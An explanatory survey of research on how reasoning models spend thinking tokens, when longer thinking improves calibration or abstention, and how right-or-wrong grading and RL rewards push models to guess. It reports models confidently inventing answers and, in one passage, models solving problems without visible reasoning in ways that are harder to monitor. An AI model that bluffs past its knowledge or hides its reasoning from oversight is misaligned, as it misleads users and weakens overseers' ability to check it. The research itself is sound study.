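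### Where the price of a token comes from

These calculations require knowing how much a unit of thinking must raise the score to be worthwhile. When many questions share a budget, the budget determines that amount. For example, Dean and Boddy's robot has one processor and may have to prepare for several events. When returns diminish, their procedure gives each small slice of time to the event where more thinking would raise the value of the robot's response fastest.

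The same procedure works for questions. The table shows how much each successive block of 1,000 tokens would add to the expected score on three invented questions.

| Question | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With six blocks available, it is best to take the six largest gains, which gives two blocks to A, four to B and none to C. The total gain is 1.50 points, compared with 1.32 if each question gets two blocks. Any threshold between 0.08 and 0.10 points per block produces this allocation without comparing the questions directly, because the model uses every block on each question that adds more than the threshold. If the budget shrinks to three blocks, the threshold has to rise to between 0.20 and 0.25. With either budget, the model should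 answer or abstain immediately on question C.

The procedure depends on diminishing returns. If the first three blocks given to a question gain nothing and the fourth gains a full point, a rule that allocates one block at a time will never start on it. Dividing time among one-shot tasks is a packing problem, since each task gets either its full time or nothing. Dean and Boddy note that algorithms can solve it, but not by following the steepest gain. Dividing time is also harder when the tasks feed into one another. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when one system combines several anytime algorithms.

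For a single question, the penalty on each token of thinking should depend on how long the user can wait. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to determine whether a fruit is edible. A correct answer is useless if the fruit spoils before the agent finishes, but a botanist compiling an encyclopedia can wait. *Re-FORC* therefore lets the user set the penalty per token when asking the question.

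### Pandora's box

A model can also start a fresh attempt or pass the problem to another model, so it may have several ways to use its next tokens. In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem of this kind, known as Pandora's box. A person faces several closed boxes, each of which holds a random reward with known odds and has a fee to open. The person can open them in any order, stop at any time and keep the best reward found.

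The solution gives each box a number that Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, call its fair cap. This is the reward in hand at which opening the box would just break even. If the box contains a random reward *v* and costs *c* to open, its fair cap *τ* satisfies

E[max(*v* − *τ*, 0)] = *c*.

The best policy is to open the box with the highest cap, and to stop once the best reward so far is at least as large as every remaining cap.

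If a box contains 1 point with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, its cap is 1 − *c*/*p*. Suppose a small model solves a problem 50% of the time at a cost of 0.1 points, while a large model solves it 90% of the time at a cost of 0.27. The large model has the higher expected net score (0.63 points against 0.40), but the small model should go first because its cap is higher (0.8 against 0.7). Trying the small model first and using the large one only if it fails earns 0.715 points on average, while the opposite order earns 0.67. Abstaining is equivalent to taking the contents of an open box that holds 0 points, so the system should abstain once every remaining cap is at or below zero and it has found nothing better.

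Kalayci and colleagues applied this to repeated sampling, in which a model writes many responses to one prompt and a reward model picks the best. Developers usually fix the number of responses in advance. Here each response is a box with unknown odds, so the algorithm estimates the odds from the scores it has seen. It uses an optimistic estimate of the fair cap so that a few poor early responses don't make it stop too soon. They tested it on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the stricter quality targets, it matched the average quality of fixed-number sampling with 15% to 35% fewer responses, and the savings grew as the targets became stricter. When both methods used the same average number of responses per prompt, the algorithm won more than 54% of comparisons for most of the cost settings tested.

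Re-FORC applies the idea within a chain of thought. Zabounidis and colleagues attached a small forecasting network to Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models without changing the models. At any point in the chain, the network predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly after various numbers of further tokens, up to 8,192. To train the network, they cut complete chains at regular intervals, had the model answer from each cut, and measured how often it was right.

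If each token deducts *λ* points and the forecast probability of success after *t* more tokens is *ψ*(*t*), the cap is 1 − *λt*/*ψ*(*t*). Re-FORC uses the *t* that maximizes the cap, so it can continue through a stretch in which the forecast barely rises. Suppose each token deducts 0.0001 points, and the forecast is 5% after 512 tokens but 60% after 4,096. The cap is about −0.02 for the short extension, which would mean giving up, but 0.32 for the long one, so a model that has no answer yet should continue.

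On four sets of mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model used 26% fewer tokens with Re-FORC than with fixed cutoffs, for the same accuracy. It used 21% fewer than with DeepConf, a method that stops when the model's confidence in its recent tokens falls too low. For the same number of tokens, Re-FORC improved accuracy over fixed cutoffs by at most about 4 percentage points at each of the three model sizes. Choosing among the three models and extending whichever chain had the highest cap gave a peak accuracy 1.7 points higher than the largest model alone.

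The gains were larger when one model could work on many chains for the same problem. At the highest budgets, Re-FORC was 7.5 to 13.9 points more accurate than the best version of DeepConf. With less than about 25,000 tokens per problem, though, finishing each chain before deciding whether to start another was more efficient than switching between unfinished chains. The tests covered only mathematics, with models of at most 8 billion parameters and chains of at most 8,192 tokens, so the savings could be quite different for a model that thinks for much longer.

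Both methods always return an answer, and neither penalizes a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues draw a boundary between the questions a model eventually solves and those it doesn't, which suggests that such forecasts could also be used to stop hopeless reasoning and decline to answer.

### Estimating the value of future thoughts

Weitzman's rule assumes that opening a box reveals its reward. This is true for a programming problem with a complete set of tests. In most cases, though, a finished chain of thought gives the model an answer without revealing whether it is right. Kalayci and colleagues used the reward model's score instead, and compared each response's score with an estimate of the 99th percentile of scores for the same model's responses to the same prompt. If the model always gets a question wrong, its highest-scoring wrong answer could still pass.

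When wrong answers carry a penalty, the average forecast isn't enough to decide whether to keep thinking. Suppose the forecast is that the model's answer will have a 60% chance of being right after another block of thinking. That average could describe a block that moves the chance to either 90% or 30%, or one that moves it to either 70% or 50%. The first block is worth 0.3 points before subtracting for the compute it uses, and the second is worth nothing. Re-FORC's network predicts both an average and a spread, but its stopping rule uses only the average. An abstaining model would need a good estimate of the spread too.

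Forecasts are also least accurate at the start of a chain, when stopping would save the most tokens. Zabounidis and colleagues found that their forecasts improved as the reasoning progressed, but that the network sometimes overestimated what the model could achieve and so continued sampling when it should have stopped.

Producing the forecasts also uses compute. Re-FORC's network takes little compute to run, but its training data required multiple reasoning chains per question. If a model instead writes out an estimate of its progress, each check uses tokens. Hansen and Zilberstein include this overhead in their calculation, so their policy chooses when to check next as well as when to stop. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, found that crude estimates of the value of information often suffice, saving considerable computation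 with little loss of reward.

A model could also think about whether the estimate is worth improving, and so on without end. Horvitz concluded that designers have to limit this using experience or a rule of thumb. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), a report originally written in 1990, examines how to divide resources between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it. It also lists properties that make an algorithm easier to control. Partial results should become steadily more valuable with more resources, and a small cut in resources should do little harm.

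More thinking doesn't reliably improve a reasoning model's answer. A route-planning program can measure the length of each route it finds and keep the shortest, so its result never gets worse. A reasoning model has no such measure of whether an answer is right, and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. A small cut in its thinking budget can also remove the one step that would have solved the problem.

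The three-way rule also depends on how accurate the model's confidence will be after more thinking. In the worked example, suppose the model reaches 90% confidence half the time, but is then right only 70% of the time. Answering at that point loses 0.2 points on average, so the block of thinking is worth −0.1 points even before counting the compute it uses. The model would have done better to abstain at the start.

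## Does longer thinking help a model know when it is wrong?

Longer thinking helps a model decide whether to answer only if it makes the model's confidence a better guide to whether its answer is right. The evidence that it does is mixed, and the effect depends largely on the question. Longer thinking tends to help separate right answers from wrong ones when the model can work out the answer. But if a question has no answer, or depends on a fact the model never learned, thinking longer often leads the model to answer when it should have declined.

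### Problems the model can work out

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) varied both the thinking budget and the confidence a model needed to answer. They gave the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME to s1 and to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and used the method of Muennighoff and colleagues to hold each model to budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, in steps of 100. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so they measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the three digits of its answer. They accepted an answer only if the model's confidence exceeded a cutoff of 0%, 50% or 95%.

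With no cutoff, accuracy rose with the thinking budget. With the 95% confidence cutoff, the models answered few problems at small budgets but got a very high share of them right. As thinking increased, more right answers passed the cutoff, and the average confidence in right answers rose. But selective accuracy, the share of given answers that were right, sometimes fell because more wrong answers also passed the cutoff.

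The value of the extra answers depends on the penalty for errors. Jurayj and colleagues scored wrong answers at 0, −1 and −20 points, for which Chow's rule gives confidence thresholds of 0, 50% and about 95% for answering. When an error lost 1 point, both R1 and s1 scored much higher with the 95% cutoff than when they answered everything. The two models scored about the same when they always answered, but R1 was well ahead with the cutoff and a large budget.

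An invented example shows how the penalty can change the best budget. Suppose a model with a fixed 95% cutoff gives the following answers to 30 problems.

| Budget | Right | Wrong | Score if an error loses 0 | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8,000 tokens | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | −85 |

The longer budget is better unless the penalty for an error exceeds 2.4 points. Even with a 20-point penalty, it could be better with a stricter cutoff if the five wrong answers have lower confidence than most of the right ones. A developer who raises the budget should therefore reconsider the cutoff. Jurayj and colleagues don't claim that 95% is the best cutoff for any penalty, and they don't subtract points for tokens used. Their test covers only 30 problems, all of which have answers.

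### Questions with no answer

AbstentionBench covers the opposite case with 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary math and science problems. For example, a problem about a baker who makes 40 rolls and sells 15 would become "How many rolls are left?"

One study compared two reasoning models with the instruction-following models they were trained from: a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in math and science, where their training had made them stronger. They often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

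To test the effect of budget alone, Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of thinking. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with the budget. For unanswerable questions, abstention did not improve on school math problems with their context removed, and it fell on another set of altered word problems. The distilled R1 showed the same trend, but changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

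The chains of thought often contained doubts that the final answers left out. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their automatic judge the chain as well as the answer, it detected more expressions of uncertainty. It also counted more abstentions on questions that did have answers, particularly for s1, whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Developers therefore can't fix the problem just by making a model decline whenever its chain contains doubts, because the chain of a model that habitually checks its work will contain doubts about sound answers too.

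A system prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing needless abstentions. This suggests that the models can recognize some of the cases where they should abstain, but answer anyway without the prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training favors definite answers, and they doubt that a prompt can supply the missing ability to reason about uncertainty.

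### Calibration and the length of reasoning

Other researchers ask models to state their confidence and then measure calibration, often with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. If a model gets three of four answers right at 95% confidence and two of four right at 50%, the gaps are 20 points and 0, so the error is 10 points.

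Reasoning models are generally better calibrated than ordinary ones. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six datasets and found better calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, a distilled R1 had a calibration error of 4.2 points, against 12.9 for Qwen2.5, although their accuracy was nearly the same. GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on a set of factual questions even though it got fewer of them right.

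Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the chains at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models' chains went on. In one chain, the answer was Cleisthenes throughout, but the model's confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered after it ruled him out. When the researchers removed such exploration and backtracking from the chains, calibration worsened significantly.

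These results are compatible with AbstentionBench's, even though both experiments include reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 32B. Yoon and colleagues asked models for a confidence level, and three of the six rarely reasoned about their confidence until the researchers started that part of the chain for them. In AbstentionBench, models normally have to decline without being prompted to. A model might estimate its confidence well when asked but still not use such an estimate to decide whether to answer.

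*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison, also found that stated confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models. The average correlation was 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the others. But the models differ in much more than how long they think, and experiments that vary a single model's thinking budget give less consistent results.

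ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 at three effort settings on 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The first increase in effort helped and the second didn't. Some of the improvement may simply reflect more right answers, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

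Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no consistent benefit from higher reasoning effort. They asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort setting. At higher effort the models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, but across all the reasoning models the ranges were not significantly more likely to contain the true figure.

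Abstention makes it harder to compare a model's errors across effort levels. At low effort, Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable estimate for 21.5% of the questions, and its typical error on the rest was 15.9%. At high effort, it answered every question, and its typical error was 20.9%. Hobor and colleagues attribute the higher error to selection, since the questions it answered at low effort were easier. More effort may therefore not have made its estimates worse.

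Several other experiments found that longer thinking does harm. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of effort, and found that calibration error rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, though, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so any rise in confidence makes it worse. The same rise on questions that the model gets right could improve calibration, and Jurayj and colleagues found higher confidence in right answers. Both effects can occur in the same model, and the overall result depends on how many of its answers are right.

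Selection of this kind can't explain a result in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which asked models for their confidence before and after solving each problem. Confidence was often more accurate afterwards. But on logic problems, the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 34 to 47 points. Its confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so moving the cutoff would not have fixed the problem.

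Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its thinking budget grew. This is weaker evidence here because the model had to predict how confident climate scientists were in statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, rather than judge its own answers.

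### More thinking, more answers

Longer thinking can solve a Game24 puzzle because the four numbers and the rules contain everything needed to find the answer. But if a model never learned an obscure person's birthday, longer thinking can't recover it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) make this argument formally in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. A chain of thought is produced from the question and the fixed model, so it can't add information about an arbitrary fact that neither contains.

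The argument applies more directly to accuracy than to calibration. A model that doesn't know a birthday could still discover by thinking that it doesn't know. The trivia results of Yoon and colleagues suggest that this sometimes happens, but Zhao and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions and instructed 12 of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise write "I don't know". On one set, SimpleQA, raising the reasoning effort increased the share of questions answered wrongly by 25 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and by 9 points for GPT-5.

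Most of these errors replaced abstentions. When gpt-oss-20b newly got a SimpleQA question wrong at higher effort, it had declined to answer at lower effort in 95% of cases. xAI's Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it thought longer, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it abstained instead of finding the right answer. Longer thinking mainly changed how willing these models were to answer, making gpt-oss-20b more willing and Grok-3 mini less so.

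Zhao and colleagues read the reasoning chains of gpt-oss-20b and saw signs of confirmation bias. In one, the model first guessed that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weak evidence that the model settled on an answer sooner at high effort. The high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens.

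*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a similar explanation, called hypothesis lock-in. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a chain that starts with a wrong guess tends to accumulate support for it. The paper's own data fit this poorly, since the calibration error of a small Llama model on 47 trick questions fell from about 10 points with a light budget to 1.5 points with a heavy one.

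Recent frontier models don't necessarily give more wrong answers at higher effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. The table shows the results for Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort settings. The last two columns come from subtracting the published figures, which are rounded.

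| Effort | Right | Net score | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% |
| Xhigh | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% |
| Max | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

With more effort, Fable 5.2 gave slightly more right answers and no more wrong ones. But at each setting, when it didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, that share was only 4%, a far larger difference than any between Fable 5.2's effort settings. Effort had a similarly small effect on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh in an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis ranking. These comparisons don't include low effort, where an increase might matter more.

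### What stated confidence predicts

A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to give an answer as well as the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the two with an experiment adapted from animal research. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. It later saw its answer again, along with its chain of thought if it was a reasoning model, and chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The model didn't know about this choice when it rated its confidence.

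Kumaran measured how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kumaran used the same measure to compare the answers the model later gave with those it withheld. Across four reasoning models and four benchmarks, confidence predicted the choice to answer or withhold better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16.

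That difference alone doesn't show that confidence is unrelated to correctness, because if a model applies Chow's rule to its own estimates, its confidence will predict its choices perfectly even when the estimates are poor. Kumaran therefore looked for a part of stated confidence that predicted the choice but not correctness. In models without extended reasoning, the probabilities of the answer tokens predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. After Kumaran statistically removed what the two had in common, the rest of stated confidence still predicted abstention (0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

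The internal state of Google's Gemma 4 supported the same conclusion. Just after the model answered, and before it saw any prompt about abstaining, a simple classifier could predict from that state whether the model would later abstain, with a score of 0.94. The score for predicting whether the answer was right was only 0.66. Altering the state in a direction associated with stated confidence changed the model's later choices.

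The case is less complete for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, and the probabilities of the final tokens capture only part of it. Their choices also had some relation to the truth, since in every combination they withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Still, if stated confidence partly measures readiness to answer, a rise in confidence after longer thinking may not reflect better evidence and could be the same growing willingness to answer that Zhao and colleagues observed.

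### Thinking without visible tokens

Experiments with thinking budgets usually count visible tokens, but these capture less and less of a model's thinking. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes. A short visible chain of thought from such a model doesn't show that little computation went into the answer, and a limit on visible tokens doesn't limit all of its thinking.

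### Dividing one budget among several questions

A model that recognized when it was getting nowhere could leave a question and use its remaining tokens on another. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using exams of 5, 10 or 20 math problems. Each exam had one token budget for all its problems and listed each problem's point value. The model could take the problems in any order, skip some or return to them later. They tested five open models run locally, as well as DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

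All seven models mostly worked through the problems in the order given. The table shows how the results changed as the exams grew longer. In the first two rows, a correlation of −1 or +1 would mean that a problem's position or point value fully determined its rank by tokens used, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Measure | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens used with position in the exam (all models) | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
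| Correlation of tokens used with points available (all models) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Problems seriously attempted (open models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Problems that received no tokens (open models) | 16% | 33% | 51% |

The models also used many tokens on problems they were unlikely to solve. Fan and colleagues had each model try every problem separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of 10-problem exams, 32% of the thinking tokens went to problems that the same model had got wrong in its separate attempt, although one failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Overall, the problems the models worked on overlapped with those offering the most points per token only as much as a random selection would have.

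Telling the open models to plan how they used their budget raised the share of problems they seriously attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but it didn't make them favor problems worth more points. The order of the problems affected even the stronger models' scores. When the easiest problems were worth the most points, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower if the exam began with the hardest problems than if it began with the easiest.

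Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with having the model solve each problem separately, using an equal share of the tokens. With five problems, the models scored slightly higher on average with the shared budget. With 20 problems, all seven models did worse with the shared budget, by an average of 5 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from having to handle 20 problems in one chain.

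## Why does ordinary training reward guessing?

Language models often answer questions they should decline, in large part because of how developers train and grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, produces confident errors even if everything in the text is true. Later training should remove these errors, but developers judge the result mostly with tests that score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version with new experiments appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

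### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Suppose a model learns from 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, while others appear only once. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one from the others. If 20% of the statements are about someone who appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people the model has never encountered. This method of estimation comes from Alan Turing. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for such people about as often as the source does, but it can only guess the dates.

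Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of the model's responses that are wrong is at least

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of training statements that appear only once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration. In the example, this gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, minus *δ*. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 90%, and the formula would guarantee nothing.

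*δ* measures the difference between how often real responses and the model's own responses have a probability, as assigned by the model, above a set cutoff. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because otherwise the model could predict its training text better just by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text badly and *δ* would be large. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the model would learn how often the writers declined to answer, which has little to do with what the model itself failed to learn.

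Birthdays are a special case of a more general result. Imagine a test that mixes valid texts and random errors in equal parts. One can use a language model to sort them by accepting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If |*V*| is the number of valid texts, then

share of generated texts that are errors ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

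The factor of 2 comes from comparing the sorter's mistakes on the test with the errors the model generates. Each error that the sorter accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice its share of the test. The sorter can also reject valid text. If the model is calibrated, its output falls below the cutoff as often as real text does. Valid texts below the cutoff make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of all the model's output, so the rest of the output below the cutoff must be errors. A calibrated model that sorts 10% of the test wrongly will therefore generate errors about 20% of the time or more, if there are far more possible errors than valid texts.

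This result also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process text as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The formula for one-off facts doesn't explain every confabulation. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. They also don't think confabulation is inevitable after pretraining, because a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never confabulate.

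### Right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In Chow's rule this means *L* = 0, so the answering threshold is also 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

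Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave each model the questions alone, and again with an instruction to always guess because only right answers would count. The last column is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Score if an error loses 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
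| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. Its guesses on the questions it had been declining were therefore right only about 9% of the time. Declining was the better choice for any penalty above about 0.1 points per wrong answer, but it would lower GPT-5-mini's position on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

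Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in June 2025, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. Nine of them graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer in which the rating model detects invented details.

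Some newer tests are stricter. In a benchmark of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This gives a model a reason to leave a doubtful detail out of an otherwise sound document. But a model that can't do the task at all would presumably also get no credit for saying so, so bluffing still wouldn't lower its score.

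### The same grading as a training reward

Kalai and colleagues describe how benchmarks influence models indirectly. Developers choose data, architectures and training methods that raise benchmark scores, and methods that make a model decline to answer more often tend to lower them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that benchmarks don't directly cause hallucinations.

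RLVR encourages guessing directly because its reward is a right-or-wrong grade. Suppose that during GRPO training a model writes 16 responses to a hard problem. One is right, 11 are wrong and four say "I don't know", so the average reward is 1/16. The right answer gets an advantage of about +3.87, and the wrong answers and abstentions each get about −0.26. The 12 attempts therefore have an average advantage of about +0.09, compared with −0.26 for the abstentions, so the update makes the model more likely to attempt such problems even though 11 of the 12 attempts failed. If none of the 16 responses had been right, every advantage would have been zero, so the pressure to guess comes from problems that the model occasionally solves.

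Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how such training changes models' responses to questions that have no answer in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every question ended with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They used PPO instead of GRPO, but abstaining on a solvable problem earned nothing under either.

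OpenAI's o3-mini made problems unanswerable by deleting or blurring a necessary condition, adding an impossible one, or removing the question itself. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The altered version omits "starting with 1". After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 do have the right average, but so do the numbers from 1 to 69 without 7, so the altered problem doesn't have a single answer.

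Ordinary training could cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The first three rows of the table give the share of unanswerable questions each model declined, and the last row gives its accuracy on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the unanswerable problems.

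| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| Unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Accuracy on competition problems | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

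The three larger models learned to decline most unanswerable questions, including factual ones, although their training contained only math. The smallest model hardly learned to decline unanswerable math problems. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on the competition problems, of which there were only 40, and by at most 5 points on four other math tests. Needless refusals could account for some of that loss.

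Two authors checked a sample of the altered problems in the training data and judged that about 87% were really unanswerable, so the reward sometimes trained a model to decline a problem it could have solved. They agreed with each other only moderately, because it can take a lot of mathematics to tell whether an altered olympiad problem still has an answer.

The remedy is also narrower than the table may suggest, because the factual test consists of questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model that wrote "I don't know" to a solvable problem beyond its ability still earned nothing, just as in ordinary training. The reward taught the models to recognize missing information, but it did not encourage them to abstain when a question was answerable and they were likely to get it wrong.

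### Raters who miss errors

In RLHF, the reward depends on what people prefer, so a wrong answer loses points only if the rater notices that it is wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L* if the rater catches the error. An error that the rater misses earns 1 point, like a right answer. If raters catch errors with probability *d*, the expected reward for answering is

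*p* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *d*) − *dL*] = 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*(1 + *L*).

With *L* = 1 and *d* = 0.4, this is 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which is positive for every *p*. Guessing is then always the better choice, even when the model is certain to be wrong, because 60% of its errors gain a point and the other 40% lose one.

More generally, answering is better than abstaining when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/[*d*(1 + *L*)]. If raters catch every error, this becomes Chow's threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*).

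| Share of errors that raters catch | Threshold at *L* = 1 | Threshold at *L* = 3 | Threshold at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| 60% | 17% | 58% | 83% |
| 40% | Always answer | 38% | 75% |

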